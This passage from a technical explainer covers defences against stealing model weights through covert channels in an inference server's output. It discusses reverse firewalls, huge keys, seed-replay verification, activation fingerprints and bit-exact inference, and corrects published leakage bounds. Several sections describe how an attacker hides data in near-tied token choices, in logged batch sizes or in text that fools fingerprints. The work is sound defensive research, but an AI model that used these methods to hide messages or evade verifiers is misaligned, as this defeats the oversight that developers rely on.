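Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define *exfiltration resistance* with a game. The attacker designs a corrupted program, and a coin flip decides whether it or the honest program runs behind the firewall. The attacker sees the messages that come out, may control other parties in the protocol, and has to guess which program is running. The firewall resists exfiltration if no efficient attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. This requirement is stricter than the exfiltration game's, where the attacker wins only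 by recovering all *n* bits. Both games leave out timing, so a real reverse firewall would also have to control when messages leave.

The firewall requires very little trust because it holds no secrets and sees only the messages and public parameters. A user can also place several firewalls in a row, and only one of them has to work. By contrast, a verifier that replays responses needs the weights, so a thief might steal them from it too, and each additional verifier adds another copy.

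However, a reverse firewall cannot replace the verifier. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that strong exfiltration resistance is impossible for *commitment schemes*, in which a sender seals a message and later reveals it to a receiver. The protocol exists to deliver a message the sender chose, so a firewall cannot remove that choice without breaking the protocol. Chatbots have the same problem. A device that paraphrases each answer can remove some choices of wording, but the server could still hide data in its choice and order of facts. The device would have to run the model to determine what the answer should have been.

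Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz contrast their method, which adds randomness, with that of Bellare and colleagues, which removes the sender's freedom. Replay from a recorded seed also removes that freedom. Reverse firewalls are still useful where messages have interchangeable forms, and *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applies them to secure messaging.

### Keys too large to leak

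Another approach is to assume that a machine will leak and make its secrets too large to leak in full. In the *bounded-retrieval model*, malware sits undetected on a machine but can send out only a limited amount of data, say 100 gigabytes, so the owner uses a one-terabyte encryption key. Model weights are already this large. The cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested in 2013 that companies enlarge other secrets too, for example by keeping the Coca-Cola recipe in a one-terabyte file instead of a one-kilobyte file.

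Reading a terabyte for every message would be too slow, so the encryption program uses only a small part of the key each time. It picks a random string *R* and hashes it to select, for example, 500 positions in the key. It then hashes the bits at those positions, together with *R*, into an ordinary short key and encrypts the message with that. The ciphertext includes *R* so the recipient can find the same positions. A thief who leaked data about the key beforehand has to predict all 500 bits, but couldn't have known which bits would be selected when leaking the data.

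A thief who can take only as much data as a tenth of the key does better with a lossy compression of the whole key than with a copy of one tenth of it. With the copy, the thief would know each selected bit with probability 0.1 and guess otherwise, getting 55% right. Compression can raise that to about 68%, but the chance of predicting all 500 bits is still only about 2⁻²⁷⁴. Bellare and Dai (2017) made such schemes more efficient by reading the key in blocks, because most of the time goes to accessing slow storage.

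A thief can use lossy compression to steal model weights but not keys. Brown and colleagues showed that further training can repair a rough copy of a model, whereas a key with 68% of its bits correct is useless. The owner can also choose a key's size and replace the key after a suspected leak, but a stolen model remains useful to the thief even if the developer trains a new one.

The bounded-retrieval model also assumes that the leak happens once, before the thief has seen any ciphertext, and that the encryption program runs as specified. Neither assumption is safe on a compromised inference server. Suppose a developer protects an encrypted backup of the weights with a terabyte key that the server can read. A thief who has already copied the backup knows *R* and can put it in a prompt. The server then looks up the 500 positions, computes the short key and leaks its 256 bits. Encrypting the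 backup in a million pieces, each with its own *R*, would force the thief to leak a million short keys, but these total only 32 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a terabyte.

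## Replaying a response with its seed

To replay an answer, a verifier needs a record of how the server should have produced it. In the system Rinberg and colleagues propose, the gateway logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact version of the model and code the server should have used. A separate machine, the verification server, later picks records at random, runs a trusted copy of the model on each one, and compares the result with the text the customer received.

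### One pass over the finished text

If a verifier checks a record by generating the answer again and comparing the two texts, a single rounding difference can make an honest server's answer look wrong. Suppose the server wrote "The weather today is cold, so take a coat", and rounding leads the verifier to "sunny" instead of "cold". The verifier's sentence might then continue with "so wear a hat". Most of the later tokens would differ too, although the two runs disagreed about only one choice.

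At each position, the verifier computes which token the seed prescribes after the text the server actually sent. If the server sent "The weather today is cold" and the verifier computed a different token in place of "cold", the verifier still continues from the server's text, so one disagreement counts as one mismatch. The randomness for each position comes from hashing the seed with the position's number, so the verifier can compute it for the 300th token without first choosing the previous 299.

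Taking the text as given also makes the check faster than generating the response. A model that generates 500 tokens has to run about 500 times in a row, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each run spends most of its time moving data out of memory and does little arithmetic with it. This mode is called *decode*. A verifier that already has all 500 tokens can compute the probabilities for every position in a single pass. Servers read prompts the same way, in a mode called *prefill*. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at 3 to 10 times that of decode. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking outside providers, gives a figure of up to 100 times.

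### From a seed to a token

A model gives each possible next token a raw score called a *logit*. The sampler divides the logits by a setting called the *temperature* and converts the results into probabilities. A low temperature favors the top token, and at zero the sampler always picks it. Many servers also drop unlikely tokens first, for example by keeping only the 50 with the highest logits.

Two methods of picking a token are common. The *inverse transform*, used in the weather example, draws a single random number *u* and picks the token whose interval contains it. The intervals in that example were 0 to 0.5 for "sunny", 0.5 to 0.8 for "cold" and 0.8 to 1 for "mild". The Hugging Face library and the program Ollama use this method.

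In the *Gumbel-max trick*, the sampler draws a separate random number *u* for every token in the vocabulary. It turns each number into *Gumbel noise*, *g* = −ln(−ln *u*), adds the noise to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, uses this method because it is faster on GPUs.

| Token | Probability *p* | ln *p* | Random number *u* | Noise *g* | Sum |
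|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.48 | −1.17 |
| cold | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| mild | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −1.52 |

The method picks "cold" here, even though "sunny" is more likely. We can treat −ln *u* as a random waiting time and divide it by the token's probability. Likelier tokens then tend to have shorter times, and the chance that a token has the shortest time equals its probability, so the method samples tokens with the correct probabilities. In the table, the times are 3.2 for "sunny", 1.2 for "cold" and 4.6 for "mild". Each token's sum is the negative logarithm of its time, so the token with the shortest time has the largest sum.

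The same seed can produce different tokens under the two methods, so the verifier has to copy the server's sampler exactly. For example, if filtering leaves only one candidate, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. A verifier that draws one anyway will use different random numbers from the server for the rest of the answer.

### How rounding flips a near-tie

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up a huge number of products, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. The batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand.

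In the table above, "cold" leads by a point, far more than rounding normally shifts a logit. Suppose instead that the seed had given noise of 0.10 to "sunny", 0.62 to "cold" and −0.30 to "mild". The sums are then −0.593 for "sunny" and −0.584 for "cold", with "mild" far behind. If rounding raises the logit of "sunny" by 0.02, which moves its probability only from 50% to 50.5%, the answer changes to "sunny". The inverse transform has the same weakness when *u* falls close to a boundary between intervals.

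One changed token can redirect the rest of an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning lead to different chains of thought. In another test, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though the sampler always took the top token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite this result to explain why a verifier cannot simply require identical text.

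Rinberg and colleagues call these honest differences *valid non-determinism*. They treat the list of probabilities that the model computes, *p*, as itself a random draw from a distribution 𝒫, which covers all the ways honest runs may round. The *fixed-seed sampling likelihood* of a token *t* under the seed *σ* is then

FSSL(*t* | *σ*) = Pr[Sample(*p*, *σ*) = *t*], with *p* drawn from 𝒫

Suppose rounding shifts the gap between the two leading sums in the near-tie by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. Honest runs with this seed would then produce "cold" about 67% of the time, "sunny" about 33% and "mild" almost never. Without the seed, the probabilities were 30%, 50% and 20%.

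### Scoring the token that was sent

A verifier could measure this likelihood by running the model many times under different conditions, but that would take far more compute than generating the answer. The practical methods run the model once and assume that the rounding noise follows a bell curve.

For the inverse transform, the verifier places a narrow bell curve of width *s* around *u* and measures how much of it falls inside the sent token's interval. If that interval runs from *a* to *b*, the score is

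ln[Φ((*b* − *u*)/*s*) − Φ((*a* − *u*)/*s*)]

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *u* = 0.795 and *s* = 0.005, "cold" gets 84% of the curve and "mild" gets 16%. "Sunny" gets essentially none, because its interval ends at 0.5, far below *u*.

For Gumbel-max, the verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the winning token. The *margin* Δ is the winning token's sum minus the sum of the token the server sent. It is zero if the server sent the winning token and grows as the sent token becomes harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues use this margin directly and call the method Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". They cap very large margins so that a few extreme values do not dominate an average.

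Rinberg and colleagues use the same name for a likelihood estimate, which calculates how often the sent token would beat its rivals if bell-curve noise disturbed all their logits. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a shorter formula that compares the sent token only with the winner:

score = ln Φ(−Δ/(*s*√2))

The factor of √2 appears because both logits are noisy. A prescribed token has Δ = 0 and gets the highest possible score, ln ½ ≈ −0.69. If no formula fits the sampler, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the logits about 1,000 times, rerunning only the sampler each time, and counting how often it produces the sent token.

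The verifier accepts a token if its score is at least some threshold *τ*. The tokens that would pass at position *t* form the *admissible set*:

A_t(*τ*) = {*i* : FSSL_t(*i*) ≥ *τ*}

An attacker who wants every token to pass can convey at most log₂|A_t(*τ*)| bits at position *t*. In the example with *u* = 0.795, a threshold of 10% admits "cold" and "mild", so the attacker can convey at most one bit. A threshold of 20% admits only "cold", so the attacker can convey nothing, but it also flags the 16% of honest runs that write "mild".

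The assumed noise *s* matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the server sends "mild" in the first Gumbel example, where the seed prescribes "cold" and the margin is 1.35. The score is about −49 with *s* = 0.1, but about −1.8 with *s* = 1, which would pass a threshold of −5. With *s* = 1 and that threshold, any margin up to about 3.5 would pass, including those of all three weather words, so the seed would give no protection at this position. Rinberg and colleagues tried values of *s* from 0.001 to 1 and set thresholds by scoring about 250,000 honestly generated tokens. A threshold at the first percentile of those scores flags about 1% of honest tokens.

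### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

The likelihood estimate is sometimes badly wrong on honest text. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score, tied with much of the vocabulary. A threshold low enough to admit those tokens would therefore admit nearly every other token too.

To deal with these cases, Rinberg and colleagues also look at the token's *rank* by raw logit, before the sampler applies temperature, filters or noise. Most honestly sampled tokens are among the top 16. With a rank limit *R*, each token falls into one of three classes:

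- A *safe* token has a score of at least *τ*. It can carry log₂|A_t(*τ*)| bits.
- A *suspicious* token scores below *τ* but ranks within the limit. It can carry log₂ *R* bits, or 3 bits if *R* = 8.
- A *dangerous* token scores below *τ* and ranks outside the limit. It could be anything in the vocabulary, so it counts for the full 17.6 bits if there are 200,000 tokens.

A defender can now tolerate an occasional low score while allowing 3 bits of leakage instead of 17.6. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, this gave a better trade-off between leakage and false alarms than the likelihood score alone.

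The classes work less well as an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token in a stream of 250 responses, with *s* = 1, *τ* = −5 and *R* = 8. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams and in none of the streams from a seed-blind attacker. The attacker picked only tokens with nearly the highest logit, so its mismatches were classed as suspicious at worst. Honest Gumbel noise sometimes selects a low-ranked token, and if the replay disagrees there, the token counts as dangerous. This is very rare, but each stream contained tens of thousands of tokens, so it was almost certain to happen at least once in an honest stream. The alarm rule was not part of the original proposal, which lets each provider decide how to combine tokens and when to act.

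### How often honest runs disagree

Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times and merged the answers into a *prefix tree*, in which answers share a branch until they diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. They attribute the difference to the changing load and more varied conditions of a hosted service.

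These percentages come from a single prompt and are not mismatch rates. A point that only one answer reached cannot fork, which makes the model look more repeatable than it is. But a fork counts the same whether one answer in 1,000 diverges or half do.

The honest replays by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give the mismatch rate directly. These are the figures for each model, from 250 responses apiece:

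| Model | Tokens that differ | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

The mismatches are spread unevenly across responses. If they fell at random on responses of similar length, an average of 4.61 per response would leave only about 1% of responses without any, but a quarter of the responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B had none. An attacker could therefore hide much more in some responses than in others.

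Mismatches are also more common when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens, depending on the model, came out differently where the two were closest, compared with less than 0.1% where the gap was widest. A mismatch at a wide gap is therefore much stronger evidence of tampering than one in a near-tie.

The two models at the bottom of the table are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks handle a token, and this may amplify the noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since their four models also differ in other ways.

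Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the sent token matched the prescribed one when something was actually wrong. They used three models and collected hundreds of thousands of tokens for each setting:

| How the server ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, with the verifier's hardware and software | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Honestly, with Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
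| With weights rounded to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| With the wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of the tokens match. At most positions, one token is so likely that almost any seed would pick it, so a match there is weak evidence about the server. The useful evidence comes from the other positions, where several tokens were plausible.

The margins also show that "honest" needs a definition. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top 1% of margins began at 2.26 for the honest Hugging Face runs and at 1.35 for the model with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for this model, arguing that users must decide which differences they accept. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* used Token-DiFR to look for models that an attacker had designed to turn malicious once someone rounds their weights to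 4 bits. The test also flagged honest 4-bit models, because replay against a full-precision reference detects a departure from that reference but not the reason for it.

Within those limits, the method distinguished 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly with 300 tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a wrong seed with 100. A rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was much harder to detect when the honest baseline mixed several types of hardware.

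Karvonen and colleagues also compared replay with a test that ignores the seed and measures how surprising the text is on average, much as a perplexity filter does. They adjusted the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights to bring its average surprise back to normal. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

### Why fingerprints do not prove honest sampling

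Tokens are weak evidence of the computation behind them, because many slightly different computations produce the same token. Some verification methods therefore have the server record a *fingerprint* of its *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its logits. The verifier runs the model over the same text and checks that its own activations match the fingerprint closely enough.

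TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. To save space, TOPLOC doesn't store each value with its position, but finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores only its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In tests on several models, the method caught every switched model and altered prompt without rejecting any honest run.

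Karvonen and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides generate from a shared seed. It detects 4-bit weights from only two tokens and uses 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither fingerprint would stop a thief from hiding data in the choice of words. Suppose the attacker writes "Hi, your parcel will arrive shortly" because those words encode 101. The server can then run the real model over this sentence and record its activations, and the verifier will do the same and find a perfect match. The fingerprint proves that the model processed the text, but not that the model's sampler chose it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in another setting, where a provider writes the text with a cheaper model and uses the advertised one only to compute fingerprints.

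Fingerprints are still useful alongside replay. A verifier can use them to confirm that the server ran the right model, and use the seed to check whether it followed the sampler.

### Reproducing every bit

The methods so far accept rounding noise and try to measure it, but a GPU is more predictable than this suggests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and gets the same bits every time. The results vary when something changes the order of the additions.

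Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, set out to identify everything that does. With unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, repeated runs were identical to the last bit as long as the following stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the software versions, including the low-level routines
- the weights, in the number format that the server uses
- the way the work is divided among several GPUs
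- the batch size at each step

Two different cards of the same type gave identical results, and so did some closely related types, such as the H100 and H200. In these experiments, the results depended on how many other requests were in the batch but never on their content. All of these conditions are fixed in advance except the batch size, which the server can log as one extra number per step. If the server mixes prompt reading and generation in the same step, it must also log which requests were in each phase, and their lengths.

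The exception is *atomic addition*, in which parallel parts of a GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, and logging the settings is not enough to reproduce it. Cankaya found the problem only in certain routines that unpack weights stored as small integers. Qwen3-8B's results varied with one such routine but became identical after a switch to another. A provider can therefore often avoid the problem by choosing different software.

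A verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's chips use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials, so the emulator looks these up in tables recorded from real hardware. For Qwen3-4B at 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all of the roughly 71 million intermediate numbers compared in one attention block, a main component of the model. It failed in one case, on very short inputs to the H100, because NVIDIA's software switched to a proprietary routine that the emulator didn't cover.

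Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a small sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would keep about three server processors busy, and that imitating the order of the additions would require at least ten times as many.

If the verifier can reproduce every bit and also copies the sampler, it accepts only one token at each position, so an attacker can no longer hide data in the choice between near-tied tokens. However, prefill and decode add numbers in different orders. To match a server that generated its answer step by step, the verifier has to repeat those steps with the recorded batch sizes, which takes more compute than checking the answer in a single pass.

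The verifier also has to trust the batch size. If a compromised server reports it, the attacker can try several batch sizes when two tokens are nearly tied and log the one that produces the desired token. The replay would then match, and the choice of batch size would carry the hidden data.

*Batch-invariant kernels* remove this choice. A kernel is a routine that runs on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests it handles at once. Karvonen and colleagues note that if the hardware and software are also fixed, the verifier can rerun the model and check for an exact match. According to Cankaya, the kernels from Thinking Machines reduce throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for those in its V4 models.

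Such kernels also require new code for each operation. *LLM-42*, a Microsoft project, points out that they slow down all of a server's traffic, even if only some requests need repeatable results. It proposes getting repeatability through scheduling instead. Turning off batching would also work, but a server is much slower when it handles one request at a time.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest an easier, partial remedy. When several tokens have a high likelihood under the seed, the server could choose among them by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. This removes most of the attacker's choice without requiring identical bits. Some ambiguity would remain, because rounding can also affect whether a token's likelihood is high enough for the rule to apply.

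### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with *speculative decoding*. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the simplest version, the large model keeps a proposed token only if it would have picked the same one, so an ordinary replay should still work.

Other versions involve more randomness. The large model may accept a token proposed by the draft model, reject it and draw a replacement from an adjusted distribution, or add an extra token after accepting the whole batch of proposals. Each route uses the seed differently, so Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server log which route produced each token and that the verifier run both models over the finished text. Each model still needs only a single pass, which takes little compute, and the draft model adds little to the total.

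Some versions of speculative decoding accept any proposed token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. This makes more tokens admissible at each position, which gives an attacker more room to hide data unless the verifier also checks how the draft model generated its proposals. Neither group has tested replay with speculative decoding, partly because the version of vLLM they used did not support it.

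## Three proved limits on leakage

Replay narrows the server's choice of words but does not remove it, because honest runs with the same seed sometimes disagree. Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on how much data an attacker can hide in the remaining choice. Theorem 5.1 covers every attacker whose responses pass the warden, including one with unlimited computing power and an accomplice who knows the seed. Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 are meant to give lower limits by assuming that the accomplice lacks the seed and by restricting how the server obtains its random numbers.

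### Counting the accepted responses

Theorem 5.1 concerns a warden that judges each response as a whole. Multiplying the fixed-seed sampling likelihoods of the tokens gives the probability that an honest run with this seed would produce the entire response. The response's *surprisal* is −log₂ of that probability. It is 0 bits if every honest run produces the response, 1 bit if half of them do, and 10 bits if one run in 1,024 does. The warden divides the surprisal by the number of tokens, *ℓ*, and flags the response if the result exceeds a threshold of *r* bits per token. (Rinberg and colleagues call this threshold *τ*, like their threshold for single tokens.)

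An accepted response therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−*ℓr*). The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so at most 2^(*ℓr*) responses can be that likely. As in the toy case with eight bits, the decoder makes only one guess for each accepted response. If the warden accepts *k* responses, then

ε = (*k* − 1)/2ⁿ ≤ (2^(*ℓr*) − 1)/2ⁿ

For 500 tokens and *r* = 0.1, there are 2⁵⁰ accepted responses, or about 50 bits, as in the earlier example. The argument does not depend on cryptography or on any limit on what the encoder computes.

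The same counting argument applies to a warden that tests tokens one at a time. If it accepts only tokens with a probability of at least 10%, at most ten tokens can qualify at any position, so the server can send at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per position. The actual number of bits is usually much lower, because one or two tokens tend to have nearly all the probability.

However, the count only works if the scores add up to no more than one, as probabilities do. The scores for the inverse transform meet this condition because the tokens' intervals cover separate parts of the bell curve. The short formula that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use for Gumbel-max can break it. For example, three tokens in an exact tie each get a likelihood of one half, for a total of 1.5. A defender who uses this formula has to count the tokens that pass, since the threshold alone does not limit their number.

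The limit holds for any version of the warden that flags at least as much as the simple rule. Rinberg and colleagues expect it to hold for refined versions too, but their scheme with safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens can flag less. Suppose a defender tolerates up to five suspicious tokens in a 500-token response, each could be any of eight tokens, and every other position has a single safe token. Choosing among eight tokens gives 3 bits at each of the five positions, or 15 bits in total. The attacker also chooses where to put the five tokens, and the roughly 255 billion possible placements add another 38 bits. An accomplice with the seed can read both choices, so the response carries about 53 bits, or 0.11 bits per token.

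### The false-alarm term

Theorem 5.1 also gives a limit on false alarms:

α = |𝒯|^*ℓ* × 2^(−*ℓr*)

The vocabulary has |𝒯| tokens, so there are |𝒯|^*ℓ* possible responses of length *ℓ*. Each response that the warden flags has a probability below 2^(−*ℓr*), so the total probability of the flagged responses is below |𝒯|^*ℓ* · 2^(−*ℓr*).

This limit on false alarms is correct but never useful. It equals 2 to the power of *ℓ*(log₂|𝒯| − *r*), which is below 1 only when *r* is greater than log₂|𝒯|. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, log₂|𝒯| is 17.2 bits, the most a token can carry even without a warden. At *r* = 17.3 and 500 tokens, the limit on false alarms is 2⁻⁴³, but the limit on leakage is higher than what a token can carry. At *r* = 0.1, the leakage limit is strong, but the limit on the probability of a false alarm is about 2 to the power of 8,560. The derivation assumes every possible string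 of tokens could be almost likely enough to pass, although their probabilities would then add up to far more than one.

The defender therefore has to measure how often the warden flags honest responses. Suppose the seed fully determines the token at 98% of positions. At the other 2%, which the seed picks at random, rounding leaves an even choice between two tokens. A 500-token response then has ten ambiguous positions on average, and each adds one bit to its surprisal. If the defender sets the threshold at this average, 0.02 bits per token, the warden flags about 42% of honest responses. At 0.036 bits per token, which allows 18 ambiguous positions, it flags about 0.7%. To get this lower rate, the defender has to accept a leakage limit almost twice the average entropy of honest responses.

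That calculation depends on how the ambiguous positions are spread. A defender who doesn't know this can still use Markov's inequality, which limits the share of false alarms to at most the average surprisal divided by the threshold, here 10/18, or 56%. This guarantee is weak, but it is below one, unlike the theorem's.

The formal definition of security also requires the limit on false alarms to hold for every seed separately, which is stricter than requiring it on average. In the example, a seed that produces 19 ambiguous positions violates this requirement because the warden flags every honest response with that seed.

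### Free and forced positions

For the other two theorems, Rinberg and colleagues use a simpler model of replay. At each position, the warden permits certain tokens, which depend on the prompt, the seed and the text so far. With probability *p* over the choice of seed, it permits *q* tokens, and the server may send any of them. Otherwise it permits only one. We can call the first kind of position *free* and the second *forced*. The model ignores how likely each permitted token is, so it applies to any warden that accepts or rejects individual tokens.

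Rinberg and colleagues use *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, which gives a 500-token response ten free positions with two options each. The right value of *p* depends on how close to a tie two tokens must be before the warden tolerates either. For their seed-aware attack, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues counted the positions where the runner-up's score came within a chosen distance of the winner's. The four models gave these ranges:

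| Largest gap between the scores | Share of positions within the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.7% to 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% to 4.7% |

The share grows almost in proportion to the gap. A value of 2% corresponds roughly to the middle row, where the two tokens' sums of log-probability and Gumbel noise differ by less than about 0.09. A warden that tolerates larger differences would need a larger *p*, and perhaps a larger *q*.

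### When the server can look ahead

Theorem 5.3 allows the server to explore alternative responses before it sends one, but only to a limited extent. It makes three assumptions:

- The random number for each position depends on the tokens that come before it.
- A cryptographic hash function with a secret key produces these numbers.
- The number of hash values that the attacker obtains is at most proportional to the length of the response.

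The attacker can then send at most (*p* + ε) log₂ *q* bits per token, except with a small probability. Here ε is any fixed margin above zero, not the advantage in the exfiltration game. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, the limit is 0.02 bits per token plus the margin, or a little over 10 bits in a 500-token response.

The idea of the proof is that an attacker needs unusual luck to find a response with many more free positions than average. For one given response, the probability that a share *p′* or more of its positions are free is at most e^(−*ℓD*), where

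*D* = *p′* ln(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *p′*) ln[(1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)]

An attacker with *N* hash values can examine at most *N* candidates, so the chance that any of them is this lucky is at most *N* times the chance for a single candidate. For long responses, the exponential term more than offsets the factor of *N*.

The margin has to be wide at ordinary lengths. With 500 tokens and 1,000 hash values, the formula gives a chance of failure as low as about 0.2% only when *p′* reaches 6%, which makes the limit 0.06 bits per token, three times the headline value. With 5,000 tokens and 10,000 hash values, a *p′* of 3.2% is enough.

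The argument also has a gap. Multiplying by *N* is valid if the attacker lists the candidates before seeing any hash values, but a real encoder can choose which candidates to try next based on the hash values it has already seen. Suppose it reaches a free position with two permitted tokens. It follows both continuations in parallel and keeps the one that reaches another free position first. The average wait for the next free position falls from 50 tokens to about 25, so nearly 4% of the positions in the final response are free. This requires only two hash values per token, which the theorem allows, but the proof implies that a share this far above 2% is practically impossible in a long response.

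This strategy does not leak 0.04 bits per token, because the encoder uses all its choices for steering and has none left to encode the message. But it means the proof does not establish the stated limit.

A direct count gives a slightly weaker limit with fewer assumptions. Each position multiplies the average number of permitted responses by 1 + *p*(*q* − 1), which is 1.02 here. After 500 positions, the average is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, so the attacker recovers an *n*-bit challenge with probability at most 20,000/2ⁿ. One response can therefore carry at most about 14.3 bits, or log₂ 1.02 ≈ 0.029 bits per token. This limit holds however long the encoder searches, and even if the accomplice knows the seed, as long as the attacker cannot influence the seed and every position has the same chance of being free.

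The count exceeds the simple estimate of 10 bits because some choices lead to text with more free positions, and these branches contain a disproportionate share of the permitted responses. With two options per free position, the conditions of Theorem 5.3 could at best reduce the limit from 0.029 to 0.02 bits per token. They would matter more if each free position permitted more tokens. For *q* = 8 and the same *p*, the direct count gives 0.19 bits per token, while *p* log₂ *q* is 0.06.

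### When randomness arrives one token at a time

Theorem 5.2 covers a design in which the server cannot look ahead at all. A trusted component holds what is needed to compute the random numbers, and it releases the number for the next position only after the server has committed to the current token. The seed is longer than the response, the accomplice does not have it, and the numbers come from a hash function that the proof treats as perfectly random. Rinberg and colleagues call this their most interactive design and expect it to limit leakage very strongly.

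The printed limit, in bits per token, is

log₂ *q* − *h*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*q* − 1)

Here *h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. At *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, the last term is zero and the result is 1 − *h*(0.98) = 0.86. This is more than forty times the limit in Theorem 5.3, although the conditions are stricter.

The printed formula doesn't match the proof, which treats each token as a symbol sent through a noisy channel. In the proof, the accomplice receives the server's chosen symbol at a free position and a uniformly random symbol at a forced one. The formula instead describes a channel that delivers a *wrong* symbol with probability 1 − *p*. If there are only two symbols and the channel is wrong 98% of the time, the accomplice can swap every 0 and 1 and be right 98% of the time.

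A random symbol is right half the time by accident, so the accomplice's error rate is only (1 − *p*)/2, or 49%. The channel's capacity is then

1 − *h*((1 − *p*)/2)

which is about 0.0003 bits per token. The table compares the two formulas for *q* = 2, along with the value of *p* log₂ *q* from Theorem 5.3:

| Share of free positions, *p* | Theorem 5.2 as printed | Capacity of the channel described | *p* log₂ *q* |
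|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows which one is right. If no position is free, the server cannot send anything, but the printed formula allows one bit per token. For any *p* between one third and one, the formula gives less than an attacker could send, so it is not a safe overestimate either. The mistake seems to come from the general theorem about channel capacity in the revised paper's appendix, which has the same formula.

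With *q* permitted tokens, the accomplice's error rate is *e* = (1 − *p*)(*q* − 1)/*q*, and the capacity is log₂ *q* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*q* − 1). When *p* is small, the capacity is close to (*q* − 1)*p*²/(2 ln 2). Increasing the number of permitted tokens from two to four raises the capacity from 0.0003 to about 0.0009 bits per token.

The corrected capacity is about seventy times lower than 0.02, although the server has the same number of free positions in both cases, because of what the accomplice can infer. Suppose the server and the accomplice label every token 0 or 1. To send a 1, the server picks a token labelled 1 at every free position. In 10,000 tokens there are about 200 free positions and 9,800 forced ones. The forced positions produce about 4,900 ones, give or take 50, so the accomplice counts about 5,100. If the server sends a 0 instead, the count is about 4,900. The accomplice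 can tell these apart about 98% of the time, but this method takes 10,000 tokens to send one bit, and even the best possible code needs about 3,500 tokens per bit.

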